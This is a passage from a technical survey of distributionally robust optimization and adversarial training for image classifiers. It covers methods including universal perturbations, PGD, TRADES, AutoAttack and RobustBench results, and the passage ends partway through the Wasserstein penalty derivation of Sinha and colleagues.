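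The true distribution of images, unlike a sample, may produce an adversarial example by chance. Suppose such images have a total probability of one in a million. With a KL radius of 0.5, the attacker can raise this to about 5%, and raising it to 50% would take a radius of 6.2. An attacker who instead moves each image slightly can often push the error close to 100%.

Reweighting also does less than one might expect about the errors that do occur in the data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that minimising the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball amounts to minimising the ordinary error. The Pearson divergence shows why. Every example is either right or wrong, so the attacker's best plan is to give all the wrong ones the same large weight and all the right ones the same small weight. If the ordinary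 error is e, the worst-case error is

e + √(ρ·e(1 − e)),

until it reaches 1. With ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 5% becomes 20%, and 10% becomes 31%. The worst-case error depends only on e and rises with it, so both criteria rank classifiers in the same order. The theorem covers every f-divergence, as long as the worst-case error stays below 1.

In practice, training minimises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy (minus the log-probability of the right label) instead of the error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that using a smooth loss doesn't help much. If the defender knows P exactly and can choose any classifier, one solution to the robust problem makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. With a finite sample, a limited model and two classes, any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper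 loss. The robust classifier can differ from the ordinary one, but mainly because robust training gives outliers more weight. For linear classifiers on MNIST, the reweighting method raised the ordinary error from 10.0% to 11.5%.

They argue that the attacker has too much freedom because each example can have its own weight. They instead sort the data into groups, for instance by class or image source, and let the attacker change only the proportions of the groups. On a dataset of letters, this cut the worst-case error under changing class proportions from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. That is worthwhile if the mix of classes is likely to change. The method doesn't protect against perturbed images, because the attacker in this setup still can't create any.

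### One shift for every image

The simplest way to create new images is to add the same vector v to all of them, so that T(x) = x + v. The ambiguity set then consists of shifted copies of P, and the worst-case loss is

sup over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ(θ; x + v, y)].

The attacker has to choose v before seeing any particular image, so this loss cannot exceed the adversarial risk, which uses the worst perturbation for each image.

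A shared shift isn't very effective against a two-class weighted-sum classifier, because it changes w·x by the same amount for every image and so can push one class towards the threshold only by pushing the other away. If the classes are equally common and the classifier is accurate, the attacker can't raise the error much above one half. With 1,000 classes this limit disappears, since a shift that makes the network give every image the same label produces an error of 99.9%.

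Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such shifts for six networks trained on ImageNet. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding v to an image doesn't change its label, the algorithm finds the shortest extra vector that does, adds it to v, and projects the result back into the permitted ball. It repeats the pass until v changes enough labels.

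They computed v from 10,000 training images, allowed it to change each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 steps, and added it to 50,000 new images. This changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. These percentages differ slightly from error rates, because a network may have mislabeled some of the images to begin with. Most of the changed images received one of a few dominant labels, as expected from the argument about 1,000 classes. Shifts computed for one network also worked on others. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks.

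All six networks are old, and none had any defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend one of them by continuing its training with universal perturbations added to about half of the images. A newly computed shift still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%. They used a fixed pool of ten perturbations, so the result doesn't show how well a network would do if training kept searching for the worst shift as the network changed. A perfect defence against shared shifts would still not guarantee protection against an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image.

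### Rotation, snow and other known changes

Many changes that confuse classifiers are not the work of an attacker. A camera tilts, or it starts to snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, describe such changes with a function G(x, δ), where δ sets the kind or amount of change. For rotation, δ is an angle. The defender then solves

min over θ of E_P[ max over δ of ℓ(θ; G(x, δ), y) ].

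Each image can have its own δ, so the attacker's map is T(x) = G(x, δ(x)). The attacker can rotate one photograph to the left and another to the right, but can't change them in any other way. The search is easy because the attacker chooses only one number per image.

Neither this set nor the W∞ ball for a pixel budget contains the other. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can move a sharp edge and turn black pixels white, a change far larger than a budget of 8/255 allows. The ball, in turn, allows many faint patterns that no rotation can produce.

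There is no formula for making a sunny photograph snowy, so Robey and colleagues trained generative networks to do this from unlabelled images. They then trained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with added snow, frost, blur and other corruptions. When the defender knew which kind of change to expect, their classifiers beat those trained with other methods, including ordinary and adversarial training, by up to 30 percentage points. A model of snow learned on one dataset could also help on another, and the researchers could combine two models to prepare for two changes at once.

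*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the approach and notes that it works for any source of variation that G can capture. The protection therefore depends on how well G captures the variation the classifier will face. If G produces only light snow, the worst-case loss doesn't measure how the classifier will perform in a blizzard.

### Maps that a network learns

A neural network can represent a much richer family of maps than a formula with one adjustable number. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced FlowDRO in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Its map T is a flow, which is a network that moves each input along a continuous path and can also run backwards. They hold the classifier fixed and train the flow to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty on the squared distance that inputs move. This penalty corresponds to a W₂ ball, which limits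 the average squared distance. For a continuous P, optimal transport theory narrows the search to maps that are gradients of convex functions.

A learned map can be applied immediately to images outside the training set, whereas a per-image attack has to start a new search for each one. A learned map also scales better than older methods for Wasserstein DRO, which solve a linear program whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of examples, so 5,000 images need about 25 million variables.

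A flow can't produce every map. It can't send both 0 and 1 to 0.5, as T did in the first example of a pushforward, because a reversible map can't send two points to the same place, although it can bring them arbitrarily close together. A more serious limit is that the network has to learn a single rule for all images, so it may miss a perturbation that a separate search on one image would find.

FlowDRO did well as an attack on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence. The baseline was projected gradient descent (PGD), a per-image attack that takes many small gradient steps and projects back into the permitted ball after each.

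| Attack | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.02% | 2.03 |
| PGD, ℓ2 ball | 61.44% | 6.22 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ ball | 41.57% | 10.51 |
| FlowDRO | 24.22% | 32.32 |

These results don't show that a learned map is a better attack under a fixed per-image budget, because Xu and colleagues gave the attacks the same mean squared perturbation over the test set, which let FlowDRO move some images farther than others. They also trained the flow on compressed versions of the images, 192 numbers each, so it tends to change what a picture visibly contains instead of adding faint noise. The PGD results are also surprisingly weak. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) reduced another undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so PGD probably had a much smaller budget or poor settings in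 the FlowDRO comparison.

Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers against their flows, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under strong PGD attacks, these classifiers made clearly fewer errors than ones trained with an earlier Wasserstein method that perturbs images individually. Under weak attacks the difference was small, and in one case the earlier method did better. Separating two classes is much easier than separating ten, so this is only modest evidence that learned maps are good adversaries to train against.

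### A distribution around each image

If the attacker may use any measurable map that moves each image by at most ε, it can choose each image's perturbation separately, and the worst-case loss equals the adversarial risk. But a real attack may not find the worst perturbation, and a network can learn to resist one particular attack. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step perturbations. It labelled 79.86% of images correctly under a single-step attack, but only 0.01% correctly under all six of their attacks.

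Their proposal is to train on a whole distribution of perturbations around each image, in the hope that it covers what many different attacks would find. Simply maximising the expected loss won't produce such a distribution, because a random attack does best by always choosing a worst point. They therefore add a reward for spread. For each image, the attacker chooses a distribution p of perturbations δ within the budget to maximise

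E_p[ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)] + λ·H(p),

where H(p) = −E_p[log p(δ)] is the entropy, which is larger when p is more spread out.

If p can be any distribution, the attacker's best choice has density proportional to exp(ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)/λ). Suppose there are two possible perturbations, with losses of 2 and 1. With λ = 1, the attacker uses the higher-loss one 73% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.73. With λ = 0.1, the attacker almost always uses it, and the expected loss is almost 2. A larger λ gives more varied perturbations but a weaker attack.

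A general distribution over 3,072 pixel values is too complicated to handle, so Dong and colleagues use simpler families. In the version that worked best, they draw a vector u from a normal distribution with independent coordinates and set δ = ε·tanh(u). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, δ always stays within the ℓ∞ budget. They adjust the mean and spread of u for each image by gradient steps. Each step uses several random samples, so training takes several times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Two other versions use a network to predict the distribution from the image, which is faster.

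On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the method reached a robust accuracy of 50.56% under all six attacks, compared with 48.26% for adversarial training with PGD. Both had about 87% accuracy on clean images. The gains were similar on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of photographed house numbers. Against a better-tuned version of adversarial training, the method led by only 0.8 points under 100 steps of PGD (55.0% to 54.2%). The extra variety seems to help, but part of the original gain came from a baseline that could have been tuned better.

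Dong and colleagues' method is mathematically closer to DRO than their description suggests. They consider it essentially different because it looks for a distribution around each image instead of modelling a change in the data distribution. But a distribution of perturbations for each image is a Markov kernel, and applying it to P gives a distribution in the W∞ ball. The difference is the entropy term, which leads the attacker to choose more varied perturbations with a lower loss.

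### Two distances called Wasserstein

The set of all maps within ε also depends on how we measure the distance between two images. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, replaced the usual pixel norms with a Wasserstein distance. They treat an image's brightness as mass spread over the pixels, scaled to total 1, and measure the work needed to rearrange one image into the other. Moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel takes 0.1 units of work.

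This distance often ranks changes differently from the pixel norms. If a small black-and-white picture shifts one pixel to the right, some pixels may go all the way from black to white, the largest possible ℓ∞ change, but the brightness has moved only one pixel. If every pixel instead becomes slightly greyer, the ℓ∞ change is small, but brightness may have to move halfway across the picture.

Wasserstein distance can compare two images, by moving brightness between pixels, or two distributions of images, by moving probability between whole images. These uses are easy to confuse. If an attacker swaps two very different pictures with the same label, each new picture is far from the one it replaced, but the distance between the distributions before and after the swap is zero, as it was for the swapped points 0 and 1.

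One can also use both distances at once. If d in the definition of W∞ is Wong and colleagues' distance between images, the W∞ ball contains every distribution an attacker can produce by moving a little brightness within each picture.

In experiments by Wong and colleagues, such an attacker with a budget of 0.1 cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the same kind of attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on clean images. A network trained for provable robustness to small ℓ∞ perturbations had 61% accuracy under attack and 66% on clean images, so some protection carried over from ℓ∞ to the attacker's distance.

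The 76% figure is probably too high. After each gradient step, the attack has to return the image to the permitted set, and Wong and colleagues did this only approximately to save time. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reported that this approximation is sometimes too crude and produces weaker attacks than an exact method.

Robustness is harder to prove under a Wasserstein budget than under a pixel-norm budget. Many proofs start from a range of possible values for each pixel. Under a Wasserstein budget, an attacker can often move all the brightness out of any one pixel, or fill it from its neighbours, using little of the budget, so the ranges run from black to white and the proof gives no useful bound. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) avoids this problem by adding random noise to the flow of brightness between pixels, and presents its method as the first certified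 defence designed for this kind of attack.

### Letting a generative model define the set

An attacker can also create new images with a generative model, such as a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder (VAE). A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. A VAE learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and can then generate an image from random numbers. The distribution of generated images is the pushforward of a noise distribution through the model, so an attacker can change the image distribution by adjusting the model's parameters φ.

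Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, built an ambiguity set in this way from diffusion models, and Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extended it to VAEs and similar models. If P_φ is the distribution that the model generates, the defender solves

min over θ of max over φ of E_P_φ[ℓ(θ; x, y)], subject to J(φ, P) ≤ ε.

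Here J is the loss that measures how well the generative model reproduces the original data, so ε limits this loss rather than how far the pixels move. The attacker looks for a model that still fits the data reasonably well but generates examples that are hard for the classifier.

Wen and Yang proved that a limit on J also limits the KL divergence D_KL(P‖P_φ). The f-divergence sets above limit the divergence in the opposite order, D_KL(Q‖P), which is infinite if Q produces anything that P never does. D_KL(P‖P_φ) is infinite only if P_φ misses something that P produces, so the limit allows new images. For example, suppose P gives probability 1/3 to each of 0, 1 and 4, and Q gives 0.3 to each of them and 0.1 to the new point 1.4. Then D_KL(Q‖P) is infinite but D_KL(P‖Q) is only 0.105.

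This divergence doesn't depend on how far the new point is from the old ones. In the example, it would still be 0.105 if the new point were at 1,000 instead of 1.4. The KL bound therefore can't ensure by itself that the new images are realistic or that their labels are correct. Both depend on what the generative model can produce.

The 2025 version was tested only on energy forecasting. The 2026 paper adds a small test on images, with a VAE instead of a diffusion model. Wen and Yang trained a tiny classifier, with eight hidden units, on 4,096 MNIST digits. They tested it on MNIST and on digits from the US Postal Service, clean and with noise or missing patches. Their method's average accuracy was about 72%, compared with 62% for ordinary training and 67% for Staib and Jegelka's Wasserstein method. None of the tests included an adversarial attack, so the results support using these sets for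 natural changes in the data, but not yet for adversarial examples.

### How large should the set be?

A larger set of distributions covers more attacks but is usually harder to search. For photographs with 150,528 pixel values, an attacker using a universal perturbation searches for one vector of that length for the whole dataset, while an attacker who may use any map must find a separate vector for each image. A learned map or a generative model replaces these separate searches with a search over the parameters of one network, but may miss the worst case. Wen and Yang call this a tension between expressiveness and tractability. In their forecasting experiments, a wider diffusion model gave lower errors, but training with the full model took 1,897 seconds, compared with 143 seconds for ordinary training.

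Even if search time is not a concern, a set can be too large to be useful. When Wen and Yang varied the budget in the same experiments, the average error was lowest at an intermediate value. Smaller budgets kept the generated data too close to the training data, while larger ones trained the forecaster for conditions that never occurred in the tests and increased its error on those that did.

In classification, a large enough set makes the task impossible. If an attacker can move each of the points 0, 1 and 4 from the earlier example by up to 2, the "minus" point at 1 can reach 3 and the "plus" point at 4 can reach 2, so no threshold classifies both correctly under every attack. The lowest possible worst-case error is 1/3, and every threshold from 3 upwards achieves it. The worst-case objective is therefore the same for thresholds of 3 and 10, even though a threshold of 3 classifies all the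 original points correctly, while a threshold of 10 labels everything "minus" and gets the point at 4 wrong even without an attack.

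## How is a classifier trained against per-image perturbations?

The most common defence prepares for the W∞ ball by searching for a bad perturbation of each image separately and then training on what the search finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this method the form that most later work builds on. Their objective is the expected supremum, minimised over the network's parameters:

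min over θ of E_P[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where S contains the permitted perturbations. They trace problems of this kind back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on the results of the attack. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no image has a permitted perturbation that fools the network, so attacks that nobody has invented yet will fail too.

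For a neural network, nobody knows how to solve either part exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate both with gradient steps.

### Searching the ball around each image

The inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that served as the baseline for FlowDRO. It starts at a random point in the ball around x and repeats

x′ ← Π( x′ + α·sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x′, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π returns the image to the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π simply clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.

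On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations found in seven steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. A pixel value of 120 might start at 115 and, if the gradient keeps the same sign, rise by 2 at each step to reach 127 after six steps. The seventh step would take it to 129, so the projection reduces it to 128, the highest value the budget allows. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, in a direction that may stop being the right one partway across the ball.

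That difference turns out to be crucial in training. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Trained on | No attack | Single step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Single-step perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

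The network trained on single-step perturbations classifies images perturbed by that attack more accurately than clean images. The attack produces only a narrow range of perturbations, and each depends on the correct label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The network has no protection against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes close to the true maximum by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, even though the perturbations that produced them were about as far apart as random points in the ball. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that agreement between restarts can't rule out a rare, much higher peak, but the conjecture has held up well on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended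 networks, lists their network's robust accuracy as 44.04% under much more thorough attacks, not far below the 45.8% from 2017. Their MNIST network needed a longer search. Its accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

### Updating the network

The full training loop is short:

1. Draw a batch of m labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Run PGD on each image against the current network to get xᵢ′.
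3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ.
4. Replace θ by θ − η·(1/m)·Σ ∇_θ ℓ(θ; xᵢ′, yᵢ), where η is the learning rate.
5. Repeat with a new batch and new perturbations.

Step 3 looks suspicious, because the worst perturbation depends on θ and will shift as soon as θ changes. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows when a defender can ignore the shift. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image under perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over S. If S is closed and bounded, and the gradient of g in θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ, then the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is

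φ′(θ; h) = max over the worst δ of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ),

where "the worst δ" are the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, δ\*, then ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*), which is the gradient that step 3 computes.

For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight w, an input x has label +1, and the loss falls as w·x rises. If w is positive, the worst perturbation is −ε, which reduces the score to w(x − ε). The derivative of this score with respect to w is x − ε, the perturbed input, which is the same as if the perturbation did not depend on w.

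Mądry and colleagues also state that the gradient at any worst perturbation gives a direction in which φ falls. This isn't true when several perturbations tie for worst. Let x = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 in the same example. The worst-case score is −0.1w for positive w and 0.3w for negative w, so it is negative unless w = 0, which is therefore the best choice. At w = 0 every perturbation gives the same loss, so they all tie for worst. If the attack happens to return +0.2, the training step uses the input 0.3 and increases w, which raises the worst-case loss. The paper's proof shows that φ rises along the gradient, but with ties it doesn't follow that φ falls in the opposite direction.

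Exact ties are probably rare in a large network, but the clustered losses in the restart experiment suggest that near-ties are common. A training step that lowers the loss at one perturbation may leave another just as harmful. Starting PGD from a new random point each time an image is used can find other harmful perturbations.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds only local maxima. Danskin's theorem then applies only to a smaller region where the point found is the maximum, so the step makes progress against that perturbation, with no guarantee for the rest of the ball. The training loss can also be far too low, as in single-step training, where it becomes small while the true adversarial risk stays very large. Mądry and colleagues showed that the loss under PGD fell steadily during training, which is good evidence that the outer steps work, but only against PGD.

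The network also has to be large enough, because separating whole balls around images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training on the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

### A training distribution that changes with the network

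For fixed parameters θ, PGD sends each labelled image to a perturbed one. This defines a map T_θ for each label, or a Markov kernel if we include PGD's random start. A batch of perturbed images is therefore a sample from a pushforward of P, and the parameter update is an ordinary training step on that sample. The update changes the map, so the next batch comes from a different distribution.

The distribution of perturbed images has to keep changing during training, because perturbations computed on one network are less effective against another. Seven steps of PGD against the defended CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When Mądry and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. With perturbations from an undefended network it was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on clean images. A set of perturbed images prepared in advance with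 an undefended network would therefore soon be almost as easy to classify as the original data.

Each PGD step moves every image by at most α, so it moves the distribution by at most α in W∞. Weigand, Roith and Burger showed that as the steps get smaller, attacks of this kind approach a gradient flow in W∞, which is a continuous path of distributions along which the expected loss rises as fast as possible when every image has the same speed limit. The iterated attack can therefore be described image by image or as a path of distributions. This path can still end at a local maximum.

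### Separating accuracy from stability

PGD training asks for the right label everywhere in the ball. Zhang and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), split this demand in two. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

CE(h(x), y) + β·max over x′ in B(x) of D_KL(h(x′), h(x)),

where h(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs, CE is the cross-entropy loss and D_KL is the KL divergence. The first term rewards the right answer on the original image. The second penalises the largest change in the output that a permitted perturbation can cause, and doesn't involve the label at all. A network that gives every image the same output has a second term of zero, so the first term is needed to make it useful.

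Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the right one a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the worst perturbed one. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.311. With β = 6, a common setting, the total is 1.97. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, even though the network labels both images correctly. A larger β makes predictions more stable under perturbation but lowers accuracy on clean images.

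*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. PGD training reached 86.4% accuracy on clean images and 42.5% under AutoAttack, a strong standard test described below. TRADES reached 80.8% and 49.1%. A third method, MART, multiplies the divergence by one minus the probability of the correct label, so images whose correct label gets a low probability count for more. It reached 81.9% and 48.2%.

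### Recovering these methods from a transport cost

TRADES doesn't fit the distributional description as it stands. Its second term compares each perturbed image with its original, but the pushforward T#P contains only the perturbed images and doesn't link them to their originals.

Bui and colleagues solve this by writing every example as a triple (x, x, y), with two copies of the image. Moving the first copy has a transport cost equal to the distance moved, while changing the second copy or the label has infinite cost. An attack turns the triple into (x′, x, y), and the TRADES, MART and PGD losses are all ordinary functions of that triple, including a version of the PGD loss that adds the loss on the clean image. All three methods become DRO problems with the same ambiguity set and different losses.

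The ambiguity set limits only the average cost, to ε. To recover the original methods, Bui and colleagues change the cost of moving an image to

c̃(x, x′) = d(x, x′) if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and +∞ otherwise.

If the average cost is finite, the probability that an image has moved farther than ε is zero. Conversely, if no image has moved farther than ε, every cost is at most ε, and so is the average. The set therefore contains exactly the distributions that per-image attacks with budget ε, including randomised ones, can reach, and the worst case is again the average of the per-image maxima.

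They then make the cost finite again, so that it rises steeply beyond ε instead of jumping to infinity:

ĉ(x, x′) = ε + (d(x, x′) − ε)/τ for d(x, x′) ≥ ε.

With τ = 0.1, a perturbation 10% over the limit has a penalty of 2ε, which the attacker can offset by keeping other images well inside their balls. During training, the weight on this penalty increases when the average penalty exceeds ε and decreases when the average is lower.

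Training against this freer attacker raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 2.3 points for PGD training, 0.8 for TRADES and 0.9 for MART. For TRADES, clean accuracy also rose, from 80.8% to 84.4%. These gains are useful but modest. Bui and colleagues found a much larger gain on MNIST when they trained with a budget of 0.3 and tested with 0.4. Ordinary TRADES had 0.6% accuracy and their version had 94.5%, but they tested only with PGD. At the original budget of 0.3, their network's accuracy was 96.9% under PGD and 92.2% under AutoAttack, so the 94.5% is probably too high as well.

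### Gradients that mislead the attack

A defence can stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change them. Adversarial examples still exist, because an attacker can change the rest of the network's input by pushing enough pixel values across a rounding threshold.

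In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Attacks adapted to these seven broke six completely and the other partly. One of their techniques works on the rounding example. The attacker runs the real network forwards, but when computing the gradient replaces the rounding with a smooth function that roughly matches it, such as leaving the pixel unchanged. If a defence uses random numbers, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

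Some false results are easy to spot. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn all images into the same grey square, so no classifier could be that accurate against every attack within that budget.

A flat gradient can also reflect real protection. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three compared single pixels with a threshold. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a perturbation of 0.3 often leaves them on the same side of the threshold and has no effect. But when the researchers built such thresholds into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

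This problem still occurs in recent work. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a final layer that compares an image's features with class averages that depend on the network's first guess. A small change in the image can switch that guess abruptly, so gradient attacks fail because of these switches rather than because the classifier is robust. Wang notes this and tests the layer with perturbations computed on several smoother substitute models, including the original network.

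### A standard test

Adapted attacks take skill, and defenders who test their own work have little reason to look hard for attacks that break it. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs the same four attacks on every network, with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest point with a different label, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that another attack, BETA, matched AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10 networks, which is some evidence that AutoAttack misses little on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

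RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimization loop for each image, because these tend to defeat gradient attacks without making the network more robust. It also flags results that look unreliable and publishes lower figures when someone finds a better attack. Four of the published methods on its CIFAR-10 list keep less than 2% accuracy under attack.

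The corrections can change the ranking. MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and removes small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but PGD with the smooth-replacement technique reduced this to 73.10%, below that of the network it started from. RobustBench reports that the same correction lowered MeanSparse's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%. Perturbations computed on the underlying network lowered another defence from 71.28% to 64.20%. AutoAttack is a good first test, but it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and that limit can be several points too high for unusual designs.

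### From 44% to 74%

Progress on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has been steady but slow. These are selected results from RobustBench:

| Year | Main ingredient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (budget of about 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
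| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, better-chosen sizes | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their training, which resembles that in the 2017 paper, uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each image and the TRADES loss with β = 5. Since 2019, most of the improvement has come from more data and larger networks. Extra data helps so much partly because adversarial training badly overfits small datasets. Even these networks lose some clean accuracy. The 98 networks on this list that Bunzel (2026) examined in *VanillaBench* have an average clean accuracy 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

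The 73.71% result still leads the list in late 2026. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust network, but uses the uncorrected figure of 75.28%. The newest entries on the list date from 2024, so a better result may exist elsewhere. Wang reports improving several leading networks with the new final layer, but those results are hard to compare with the rest because the layer needs its own attack.

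### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the current recipe can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with formulas such as

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Better images lower B and E. The term E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data.

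With good generated images, the best network size and amount of data grow at nearly the same rate. For 100 times the computing power, the formula gives a network about nine times as large and about 11 times as much data. By this formula, the previous record holder had too many parameters and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the prediction by training a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59%, about one point more than the older network with 267 million.

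The outlook for further scaling is poor. The fitted formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect data. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that nobody finds a better method. The forecast is good evidence against relying on bigger computers alone, but much weaker evidence that robust accuracy has a ceiling at exactly 90%.

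There may be a ceiling because some attacks change what people see in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these than on the same images before the attack. If they had labelled all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the perturbed images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

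A change of 8/255 usually can't turn a horse into something else. But while an attacker can fool an ordinary network with faint patterns, a robust network ignores most of them. The attacker's search then finds changes that alter the visible content of a small, blurry picture, and it is no longer reasonable to assume that these images keep their original labels. The human figure of 90% is uncertain, because all three people were on the research team and saw only images chosen to fool one particular network. Its close match with the ceiling in the formula may be partly luck.

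Invalid images are a reason not to expect 100% accuracy, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the gap between them remains about 17 points.

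## What changes when the attacker pays for distance instead of facing a fixed limit?

An attacker with a fixed budget can move an image anywhere in the ball for free, and the loss inside the ball can have many peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit with a price. Their attacker may move an image any distance but pays γ for each unit of transport cost, and so looks for the x′ that maximises

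ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ·c(x′, x).

The cost c is usually the squared Euclidean distance, and changing a label still costs infinitely much. With γ = 10, moving an image by 0.1 costs 0.1 and moving it by 0.5 costs 2.5, so the longer move is worthwhile only if it adds at least 2.4 more to the loss. The most the attacker can gain from an image is

φ_γ(θ; x, y) = sup over x′ of [ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ·c(x′, x) ].

Sinha and colleagues call φ_γ the robust surrogate and train the network to minimise its average over the data. If the penalty on distance is large enough and the loss is smooth enough, the attacker's objective has only one maximum, and gradient ascent finds it.

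### Turning a limit into a price

Let W_c(P, Q) be the least average cost of moving P onto Q. For the squared distance this is the square of W₂, so the distributions with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ form a W₂ ball of radius √ρ. The worst case over this ball satisfies

sup over Q with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(θ; x, y)] }.

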